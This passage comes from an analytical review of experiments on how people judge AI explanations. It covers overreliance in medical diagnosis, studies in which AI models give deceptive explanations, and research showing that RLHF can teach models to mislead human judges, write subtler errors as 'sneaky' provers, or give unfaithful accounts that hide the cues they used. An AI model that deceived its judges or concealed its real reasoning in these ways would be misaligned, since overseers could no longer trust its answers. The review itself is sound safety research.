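Across all images, the four kinds of support led to about the same accuracy. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with only a written explanation than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Written explanations did the most harm when they were largely correct. Participants were then about 10 per cent more likely to agree with a wrong finding than when they saw no explanation. In one example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanations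 highly. A clinician who checks such an explanation against the image will find much of what it describes, and may take this as support for the diagnosis.

When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, people's decisions were 6.6 points better with written explanations than with heat maps. This seems to be because people tended to agree with written explanations regardless of their quality. They agreed with the AI 67.3 per cent of the time when they read one, compared with an average of 63.8 per cent otherwise.

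When correct findings came with good explanations and wrong findings with poor ones, written explanations and heat maps together worked best. In these cases, participants who saw both were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. These clinicians could use a poor explanation as a warning that the finding might be wrong, but they would get no such warning from a system that described images accurately and drew the wrong conclusion.

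Participants' preferences did not reflect these differences. They ranked the model with written explanations highest on average and the one with heat maps lowest. They also thought the heat-map model was less accurate, although all the models were equally accurate by design. The study found that a good deal of overreliance remained, but because it had no lay participants, it could not show whether medical knowledge had reduced it.

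### Screening proposals for new inventions

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied evaluators doing a real job. MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, had received 48 proposals for a global health competition. The researchers recruited 228 people to decide which should go on to the next round, and collected 3,002 decisions. The evaluators made some decisions alone, some with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal, and some with both a recommendation and a written rationale.

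An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, explains that these rationales do not show how the model works. GPT-4 produced them the same way it produced its recommendations, by generating likely text. The researchers wanted to know how such "persuasive, yet potentially unfounded" justifications would affect people's decisions.

In the 2025 working paper, evaluators who received AI advice were 19 percentage points more likely to make the decision GPT-4 recommended than those who received no advice. This figure covers advice both with and without a rationale, so it doesn't measure the effect of explanations. In the latest version of the study, which Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026) summarises, people agreed with GPT-4 about 75 per cent of the time whether or not they saw a rationale, compared with 54 per cent when they decided alone.

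The rationales had a more specific effect. Evaluators applied objective criteria, about facts in the proposal, and subjective criteria, which required personal judgement. The earlier version reports that rationales made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or rejecting it on objective grounds. But on subjective criteria, people followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they came with a rationale. This fits the idea that explanations are most persuasive when they are hard to check. An evaluator can look for a missing fact in the application, but has no comparable way to settle whether an idea is original enough.

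The researchers also recorded mouse activity. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they were given a rationale. Closer reading may have helped them find mistakes, but people who already doubted the recommendation may also have clicked more because they were looking for reasons to reject it.

The paper's conclusion about the quality of decisions has changed. In the 2025 conference version, AI recommendations led to better decisions than people made alone, and adding rationales brought no further improvement. In the 2026 version, as Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only recommendations without rationales improved decisions. Rationales made people especially willing to follow recommendations to reject, so they accepted fewer weak proposals but also rejected substantially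 more good ones. If the newer analysis is right, adding rationales cancelled out the benefit of the recommendations.

"Good" here means that a panel of four experts thought the proposal should advance. Nobody knows which of the 48 ideas would have succeeded, so the experiment can show that rationales moved evaluators away from the panel's judgement, but not that the panel was right. The panel's judgement is a reasonable standard for a competition that relies on expert judges anyway. It would be a weaker standard for a translation of a model's internal states, because the panel and the evaluators might find the same false account convincing.

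The effects were similar for the 72 participants whom the researchers classed as experts and the 156 recruited from the wider community. The experts were MIT Solve employees, sponsors or reviewers, who probably knew more than the other participants about the competition but not necessarily about health technology. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that expertise offers no protection.

Professionals can also miss errors when they are given no explanation. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts student work with a deliberately inaccurate mark, and attributed the mark either to a person or to an AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part, and they were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they believed an AI had given it. Since the work and the mark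 were the same in both cases, the difference must come from what teachers assumed about the marker.

### Instruction about AI's failings

If people defer too much because they overestimate AI, teaching them about its weaknesses might help. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. One group received the original recommendations, while the other received versions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six patients.

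Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered ones scored 73.3 per cent. The difference was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct 90.5 per cent of the time, and the second group's was correct 76.1 per cent of the time. About 70 per cent of both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

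The trial shows that trained doctors still make more mistakes when the advice contains errors. It doesn't show whether training reduces those mistakes, because all 44 doctors had taken the course.

The comparison has a further weakness. Doctors in the second group received bad advice about three patients, but they also missed the good advice that the first group received about those patients, so even a doctor who ignored every planted error would have had less help. In an earlier trial by the same researchers (*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*), AI-trained doctors who could use a language model scored 27.5 points higher than those who could not. Losing that benefit for half of the patients would lower a doctor's score by about 13.8 points, almost exactly the difference that Qazi and colleagues attribute to automation bias.

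This calculation is rough because the two trials involved different doctors and may have used different cases. It doesn't show that the doctors resisted the planted errors, and some surely accepted them. But we would expect the main result even if none had accepted them. A third group with no AI advice would have shown whether doctors did worse with bad advice than with none.

In the earlier trial, the language model on its own scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could use it. The doctors therefore either didn't ask for some of its good advice or didn't follow it. A course that only made them more suspicious of the model could worsen this problem.

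A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings that doctors saw while they worked. Seventy-two AI-trained doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 while diagnosing six patients, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Each score was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

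Doctors who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The colours and scores for individual cases seem more likely to have helped than the general information about ChatGPT's accuracy, which does not show which recommendations are wrong. The trial cannot confirm this, because doctors saw either both kinds of warning or neither. If the colours did help, the doctors were relying partly on other models to judge the advice. The benefit would then resemble the one that Kim and colleagues found from links to sources, because in both cases people received new evidence about the answer. The higher scores do not mean that the doctors became better at judging explanations.

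People may also find it hard to tell when AI advice has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), 185 medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements ranked possible diagnoses before and after using an AI. Their accuracy improved overall, with 65 students doing better and 26 doing worse. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, which suggests they noticed its influence but could not tell whether it had helped.

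None of these studies compared people who had received instruction with people who had not, so whether instruction raises the likelihood ratio is an open question. Ordinary familiarity with AI does not seem to be enough, though it is not the same as a course on AI's failings. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, experience with AI made no difference to how well people understood a model's written reasoning.

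### Learning the model's own concepts

People can understand AI in general without knowing what a particular model has learned. Even data scientists, who build such models, can misuse the tools meant to reveal what a model has learned. One study, however, taught chess players concepts taken directly from a model. It is the closest existing experiment to the training that the endorsement test assumes.

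In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) worked with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It was not trained on human games and plays better than any person, so its play may well rely on ideas that people lack. The researchers wanted to find some of these ideas and teach them to grandmasters, who hold the highest title in chess.

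They represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, the lists of numbers that make up its internal state. To find such directions, they used the program's habit of exploring many possible continuations before it moves. From a single position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a line that it considered worse, and recorded the activations at each step of both. They then looked for a list of weights, *v*, that gave the preferred line the higher score throughout:

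minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the activations at step *t* of the preferred line and the worse line. The dot product multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, leaves most weights at zero, so the concept depends on only a small part of the network.

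A direction that satisfies this condition may still be useless, so the researchers applied two filters. They first checked that a concept was new by testing whether directions drawn from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than directions drawn from human games. They then checked that it was teachable by training an earlier version of AlphaZero, which did not yet know the concept, on positions that expressed it strongly. They kept the concept only if this weaker version then made better choices in positions it had not seen. The second filter tests a concept's content, regardless of whether people find the concept appealing.

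Four grandmasters took part in the human study. They first solved puzzles based on the selected concepts without help. The researchers then showed them AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, the grandmasters tried new puzzles based on the same concepts, and all four found AlphaZero's moves more often than they had at the start.

This suggests that experts can learn something from a model's internal concepts even when nobody has put those concepts into words. But the study had no comparison group, so the players may have improved through practice, or picked up AlphaZero's general style instead of the particular concepts. With only four players, chance differences in puzzle difficulty could also have affected the results.

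The researchers measured success by the moves players found, not by whether players considered the concepts convincing. That is the better measure of learning, since a player can find an idea brilliant and still be unable to use it. The puzzles also resemble a simulatability task, in which people predict what a model will do, because the right answer was AlphaZero's own move. But a grandmaster can find the same move as AlphaZero for a different reason.

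Using a concept is also different from judging a description of it. The grandmasters never had to distinguish a correct account of what a direction in AlphaZero's network represented from a false one that would sound sensible to a chess player. In an endorsement test, they would have to do this, and the likelihood ratio would depend on how often they approved each kind of account. If training helped, the ratio should be higher for players who had studied the concept than for equally strong players who had not.

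## Explanations made to persuade

Training may help people judge explanations better, but explanations can also become harder to judge. In most of the experiments described so far, a model justified whatever answer the researchers gave it, and nobody selected its explanations for persuasiveness. Other researchers have tested explanations that argue for known falsehoods and explanations from models that learned to win approval.

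### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. Some verdicts were honest, while in others the AI deceptively called a true headline false or a false one true. One group saw only the verdicts, while another also saw an explanation of each.

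GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the explanations by completing the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because". The researchers generated several for each headline and kept those that were most relevant and least repetitive, since they wanted to test deceptive explanations at their best. Adding up the coefficients in the paper's regression gives these average ratings:

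| What people saw | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest verdict and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive verdict and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

The deceptive verdict itself caused most of the shift in ratings. Adding the explanation moved them another quarter of a point in the wrong direction, enough to make false headlines more credible on average than true ones. The paper gives larger figures for this added effect (0.32 for false headlines and −0.72 for true ones), but these are interaction terms, which measure the difference between effects, not the total change in belief.

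Explanations also made honest verdicts more effective. They widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false headlines by 0.22 points when the AI was honest and narrowed it by 0.50 when the AI was deceptive. On these figures, explanations would help people tell true headlines from false ones only if the AI were honest at least 70 per cent of the time.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, changing people's ratings by 0.68 points on average, compared with 0.39. This difference doesn't show that the deceptive arguments were better, because people who already lean towards the truth have much more room to move when a deceptive AI contradicts them than when an honest one agrees with them. The main result also didn't extend to trivia. In a parallel experiment with 610 people, deceptive verdicts strongly affected belief in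 trivia statements, but adding explanations had no significant further effect.

The researchers classed an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right. Suppose a headline reports that a city has closed its library. "The city closed all its public buildings" would be a valid argument for the headline, even if it were untrue, whereas "the city has cut its budget" would be an invalid one. People believed false headlines about a quarter of a point less when the deceptive explanation was invalid, which roughly cancelled the belief that explanations had added. But invalid arguments against true headlines worked as well as valid ones. At best, readers noticed when an argument was missing a step, which would not protect them from a valid argument with false premises. A more capable model could supply that kind of argument every time.

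Danry and colleagues found no significant relationship between people's reasoning ability and how much deceptive explanations affected them. They measured reasoning ability with three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong.

Participants also rated their own knowledge of each topic. The paper concludes that people who feel knowledgeable might be more susceptible to deceptive explanations of false headlines. Its regression supports the weaker claim that feeling knowledgeable largely stopped helping people when a deceptive verdict came with an explanation, but did not make them more gullible. When people saw only the verdict, those one standard deviation higher in self-rated knowledge rated false headlines 0.16 points lower. When they also saw an explanation, those one standard deviation higher rated them 0.05 points lower.

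In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested explanations designed to keep people's trust in wrong answers. They gave 205 people 40 exam-style questions each, with an AI's answer and explanation. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. Participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale and said what they based the rating on. In about 65 per cent of cases they named the explanation, and in those cases trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76.

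The first pair of figures exaggerates how helpless people were. Someone who spotted an error probably credited their own knowledge, so the comparison leaves out many of the errors that people caught. Across all questions, trust was about 0.4 points lower when the answer was wrong. But Fan and colleagues found that while people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, they trusted wrong answers slightly more on the hardest questions.

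### How training on approval rewards convincing errors

A model asked to be persuasive gets no feedback on what persuades readers, so its attempts may fail. The exaggerated explanations in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, for example, seemed to put readers off. Training on human approval provides that feedback by reinforcing the explanations people approve of, and it can produce persuasive errors even if nobody wants them.

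The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first rate a model's answers or choose between pairs of them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, because asking people about every answer would be too slow. Finally, the first model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

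This process checks whether an answer is correct only through people's ability to tell. If a confident tone or an invented statistic makes people accept wrong answers, the reward model learns to score such features highly, and the last step makes them more common. This can happen without the model being trained having any intention to deceive. Similarly, moths evolve better camouflage without planning to, because birds eat the ones they can see.

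The effect on the likelihood ratio follows from simple arithmetic. Let *c* be the share of answers that are correct, *a* the share of correct answers that people accept, and *b* the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

approval rate = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

Training can raise approval by increasing the share of answers that are correct, the rate at which people accept correct answers, or the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Only the first makes the model more accurate, and the third makes approval less informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a model's answers are correct and that people accept 80 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Approval is then 60 per cent, and the likelihood ratio, the first acceptance rate divided by the second, is 2. If training raises the acceptance rates to 84 and 70 per cent without changing the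 model's accuracy, approval rises to 77 per cent and the ratio falls to 1.2.

Which of the three quantities increases depends on which is easiest to change. If the model can learn to solve the problem and judges can recognise a correct solution, accuracy should improve. If the problem is too hard for the model, or judges cannot check the answer, making errors more convincing may be the only way to raise the score. The human simulator is the extreme case, because it only has to predict what a judge will believe.

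### A disputed test with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training. It compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF, using two tasks for which the researchers knew the correct answers.

In the first task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people with experience of close reading, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but it averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Participants in both tasks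 earned more money for correct verdicts.

For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' responses. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This imitated the judges, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

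| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three settings, but the models' accuracy barely improved.

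About half of the answers to the story questions were right. If exactly half were right, the judges' acceptance rate for correct answers minus their acceptance rate for wrong ones would equal one minus twice their error rate. By this estimate, judges accepted correct answers only about 4 percentage points more often than wrong ones after the model was trained on general preferences, and about 17 points less often after it was trained on judgements of similar arguments. In the second case, the judges' endorsement would have been evidence against an answer.

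The judges put no less effort into checking the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on the stories, and on the programs they spent slightly longer than they had with the untrained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Training had changed the model's errors. Before training, the model might start an argument for a wrong answer by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its fabricated evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs became more tangled, and some passed every test the judges wrote.

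Training on approval could therefore make incorrect translations consistent, and the endorsement test relies on only correct ones being consistent. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when the models were wrong. They also tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The probe worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval.

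However, the result depends on details of the training that the paper does not mention. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut off each story after fewer than 500 tokens. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86 to 88 per cent of the questions as impossible to answer from the shortened ones. The reward models received none of the story. The model usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward model lacked the information to identify it, so training could reward little except a persuasive argument.

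Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, but gave both models the whole story. They also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward increased. They conclude that faults in the set-up probably inflated the original effects, but they do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

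Wen and colleagues said they limited the information deliberately, because real judges often cannot check everything either. That fairly describes many judges, but it doesn't explain why the model being judged should be unable to read the story.

The criticism is serious, but Chandna and colleagues retrained the model in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the experiment with people. Their model was still wrong 28 per cent of the time, and the most relevant question, whether training had made those errors more convincing, remains open. For the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs. The length limit may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read, but they did not retrain that model without it.

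The original experiment is now weak evidence about commercial chatbots. It is still informative about what happens when a reward can't depend on the truth, which is part of the problem in the SmartVault. But the vault's predictor does represent what happened, so training could produce an honest report of it, whereas Wen and colleagues' model usually had no such knowledge.

### Explanations that hide the real cause of an answer

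Approval can also favour explanations that misdescribe how the model reached its answer, even when the answer is correct. In *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025), Ferreira, Aziz and Titov tested this by giving a language model a cue that it could use but wasn't supposed to. In one setting, the model solved algebra problems while it could see a "math book" containing the solutions, which it was told not to use. In the other, it chose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about someone with a particular job, and had to avoid stereotypes about the job.

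Existing reward models then scored its responses. Like a human judge, these models have only the text and cannot determine what caused the answer. They gave high scores to correct answers that did not mention the solution and lower scores to correct answers that disclosed its use, so the model received more reward for an unfaithful explanation than for an honest one.

The researchers first used a reward model to pick the best of several responses, without further training. As the number of responses rose to 16, accuracy in algebra increased from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, while the share of responses that acknowledged the solutions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. The accuracy gained from having the solution in view fell from 18.8 to 15.0 points, so the reward model was also selecting better answers in general, and the overall rise in accuracy does not show that the chosen responses copied more.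 The evidence is clearer in the pronoun task, where the share of stereotyped answers rose from 56.7 to 72.4 per cent and the influence of the job on the answer grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points. Acknowledgements rose only from 23.3 to 30.3 per cent.

Ferreira and colleagues then trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring responses to the lowest-scoring ones. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when the cue was present but the explanation did not mention the cue. When they took the most common of 16 answers, training with the larger of two reward models raised the share of unfaithful explanations from 27.2 to 33.9 per cent in algebra and from 14.1 to 25.0 per cent in the pronoun task. With the smaller reward model, the share rose by about as much in algebra but fell to 9.8 per cent in the pronoun task, so the effect depends on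 which responses a particular reward model scores highly.

Ferreira and colleagues also tried giving the reward model information about the cause of the answer. They removed the cue, asked the question again, and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, they added a sentence to the original response, before the reward model scored it, admitting that the model had used the cue. In the pronoun task with the larger reward model, this cut unfaithful explanations from 25.0 per cent to 7.5 or 11.7 per cent, depending on when they added the admission, but it made little difference in algebra.

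No people took part in these experiments, so the results don't show how often human judges would favour the same explanations as reward models. Still, a person reading the text could tell no better than a reward model whether the model had copied the solution. The remedy relies on testing the model directly, which requires researchers to know in advance which cue to remove. They would not know this for an unfamiliar model whose concepts they were still trying to identify.

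### Training models to be checkable

If training can make errors more convincing, it might also make correct answers easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct. The researchers told the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". They rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that did so.

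The two models trained in rounds. In each round, the verifier learned to separate correct from incorrect solutions, including those that had fooled earlier verifiers, and then the prover learned to convince the new verifier. The training aimed to produce a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every wrong solution that a similar prover could produce (soundness). Completeness keeps the numerator of the likelihood ratio high, and soundness keeps the denominator low.

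The researchers also asked people to judge solutions in 45 seconds each. When they trained the prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and hard to follow, and people grew slower and less accurate at judging them. With the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and were correct much more often.

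People also became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors, although this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. The same training that made helpful solutions clearer taught the model to write subtler mistakes. So the experiment shows that people judge solutions better when training has rewarded the prover for being correct as well as convincing, but not that they can safely accept a clear solution from a prover whose role they don't know.

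Another version of the game rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, as ordinary approval training does. With enough training, the prover usually learned to convince the verifier with wrong answers, and the researchers stopped each round when fewer than 20 per cent of its answers were correct. Retraining the verifier on these failures generally made it harder to fool. Human judges' accuracy did not change significantly over the rounds, but this result also came from a pilot with design flaws.

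Both versions depended on an answer key, which the researchers used to train the verifier and, in the main version, to reward the prover. They acknowledge that the method is less suitable where correct answers are too hard or expensive to collect. This limitation applies to translations of a model's internal states, since people would not need to endorse them if a reliable key existed. The method might still help if judges could learn from translations with known answers and apply that skill to translations without them, but the experiment covered only one kind of mathematics problem and did not test this.

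Models trained to write checkable solutions also lose some accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the original game's accuracy at about 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. To try to avoid this loss, they have one model solve the problem and another, the translator, rewrite its solution for a small verifier. In their experiment, the solver was correct on 57.0 per cent of problems and the translator on 56.9 per cent. A single prover trained much as in the earlier study was correct on 22.3 per cent. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

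Neither method makes explanations faithful in the sense the endorsement test requires. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as letting a reader verify a solution while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". Kim and Lee call their translator faithful, but they mean only that its final answer matches the solver's, as it did 99.8 per cent of the time. Its training doesn't require the steps to match, so the translator could score perfectly even if it replaced the solver's actual steps with tidier ones.

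## High ratings for inaccurate accounts of how a model works

Other experiments ask people to judge an account of how a model works instead of the model's answer. Researchers can test such an account by measuring whether it helps people predict what the model will do, or they can write one they know is false.

### Ratings compared with predictions

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, collected ratings and predictions from the same people. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Of the two small neural networks they used, one classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census data to classify whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

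In the forward simulation test, students studied 16 examples of a network's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They studied the same 16 examples again with an explanation of each, and repeated their predictions for the new inputs. In the counterfactual simulation test, they saw an input, the network's output and an altered version of the input, and predicted the output for the altered version. They did this once without an explanation of the original output and once with one.

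Students never saw explanations for the inputs on which they had to predict the network's output, because many explanations reveal that output. The researchers also chose inputs so that the network misclassified half of them. In the forward test, a student who could classify every review correctly but knew nothing about the network would therefore have scored only 50 per cent.

| Method | What students saw | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation | Rating (reviews) | Rating (incomes) |
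|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The most influential words or facts, with weights | +5.7 | +5.3 | 4.78 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | A rule under which the output would rarely change | +0.9 | +5.7 | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | The most similar known example | −2.6 | +9.5 | 4.45 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | Small edits that would flip the output | −0.9 | +2.5 | 3.85 | 4.61 |
| Composite | All of these together | −2.1 | +7.4 | 4.47 | 5.10 |

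The simulation columns show the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, when they received explanations. Without explanations, students averaged 69.7 per cent in the forward test and 63.1 per cent in the counterfactual test. Ratings run from 1 to 7.

Few of these explanations clearly helped. The prototype method improved counterfactual predictions (p = 0.032), and LIME improved predictions about incomes by 11.3 points when the researchers combined the two tests (p = 0.014). The paper reports 20 such comparisons, so chance alone would produce about one significant result. Most of the estimates have a margin of error of around 10 points, so some of the other methods may have helped too.

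Students rated explanations by answering the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The researchers told them to give high ratings to explanations that showed the reasons for an output, whether or not the output was correct. Students rated composite explanations second highest for both networks, although these produced no clear improvement. Prototypes did best in the counterfactual test but received the lowest rating for the income network.

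Hase and Bansal also checked whether students predicted more accurately when they rated an explanation more highly. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for incomes. They found no evidence that ratings predicted usefulness, but acknowledge that this does not rule out a link. At the top of those ranges, accuracy would be roughly 20 points higher for explanations rated 6 than for those rated 2, which would make ratings a useful signal.

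An explanation can look informative but be useless, as one example shows. The network had classed a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and the anchor explanation consisted of that single word. The altered review used "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and gave students no basis for predicting the network's output, which had changed to negative. With explanations from any of the methods, only 7 of 13 responses were correct.

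Some students said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the explained examples. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing people after every two practice examples. Participants tried to predict whether a model would class a hotel review as genuine or fake. They then edited the review to make the model less confident, and watched its output change as they typed. During practice, some also saw the words that had influenced the model highlighted.

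No kind of highlighting clearly helped people predict the model's output. The most telling case is a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, because highlights showing those weights are faithful by construction. During practice, people who saw these highlights flipped the model's output for 36.7 per cent of reviews, compared with 8.2 per cent for people without highlights. After the highlights were removed, the two groups' rates were 16.0 and 15.0 per cent. People who had practised with highlights still lowered the model's confidence by more (8.9 points against 5.9), so they had learned something, but much less than their success during practice suggested.

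### Accounts that match a model's outputs

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) deliberately built misleading explanations of a model that helps American judges decide whether to release a defendant on bail. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use. The students most wanted it to ignore race and gender, and to consider previous jail terms and failures to appear in court.

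The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using a short list of if–then rules so that people could read all of it. One rule classed African American men who did not pay rent as risky. To explain this model, an algorithm searched for other short lists of rules that matched its outputs as often as possible. To produce the most misleading explanation, the researchers removed every candidate rule that mentioned race or gender and rewarded the algorithm for including the facts that the students wanted.

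Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, and said whether they would "trust the underlying model enough to deploy it".

| What students saw | Outputs matching the model's | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
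| Explanation with the wanted facts only | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the 9.1 per cent is probably one student, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is much too large to be plausibly due to chance. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

The students' written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the rules. They were not careless, since trusting the model would have been sensible if the last explanation had been true. Their mistake was to treat a description of the model's outputs as a description of what caused those outputs.

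An explanation's fidelity, in the sense Lakkaraju and Bastani use, is the probability that it gives the same output as the model for a case drawn from the data:

fidelity = 1 − P(*E*(*x*) ≠ *B*(*x*))

An explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead. Suppose each case consists of an acceptable fact *x*₁ and a prohibited fact *x*₂, both numbers, which are always equal. The model outputs 1 whenever *x*₂ is at least zero, and the explanation outputs 1 whenever *x*₁ is at least zero. The two agree on every case that occurs, so fidelity is 1. But if *x*₂ changed and *x*₁ did not, the model's output could change while the explanation's would stay the same.

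Real facts about people are rarely perfectly correlated, so a second proof covers near matches. Imagine a substitute model that never uses the prohibited facts but reconstructs them from others, as one might guess race from a postcode. The best explanation of the substitute that avoids those facts disagrees with the original model in at most

*L* + 2*ε*ᵣ + *ε*ₐ

of cases. *L* is how often the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the original model, *ε*ᵣ is how often the substitute does, and *ε*ₐ is the accuracy lost by avoiding the prohibited facts when explaining the substitute. If all three are small, an explanation can be an excellent match for a model that it misdescribes.

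This weakens the argument that inconsistencies will expose incorrect translations. The misleading bail explanation was consistent with almost everything the model did, because the facts it cited were correlated with the ones the model used. More data of the same kind would not expose the error. Someone would have to change one fact at a time, just as researchers can remove a step from a model's reasoning text to see whether the answer changes. Machine-written descriptions of a model's activations can have the same problem if they describe what usually accompanies an activation instead of what it does.

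People may be less easily misled if they can ask questions. In a small follow-up, six other law students could request different explanations of the same model, such as one showing how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted it. However, these students had already said that race and gender should play no part, so they knew what to ask about, and people studying an unfamiliar model might not.

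### Charts that data scientists misread

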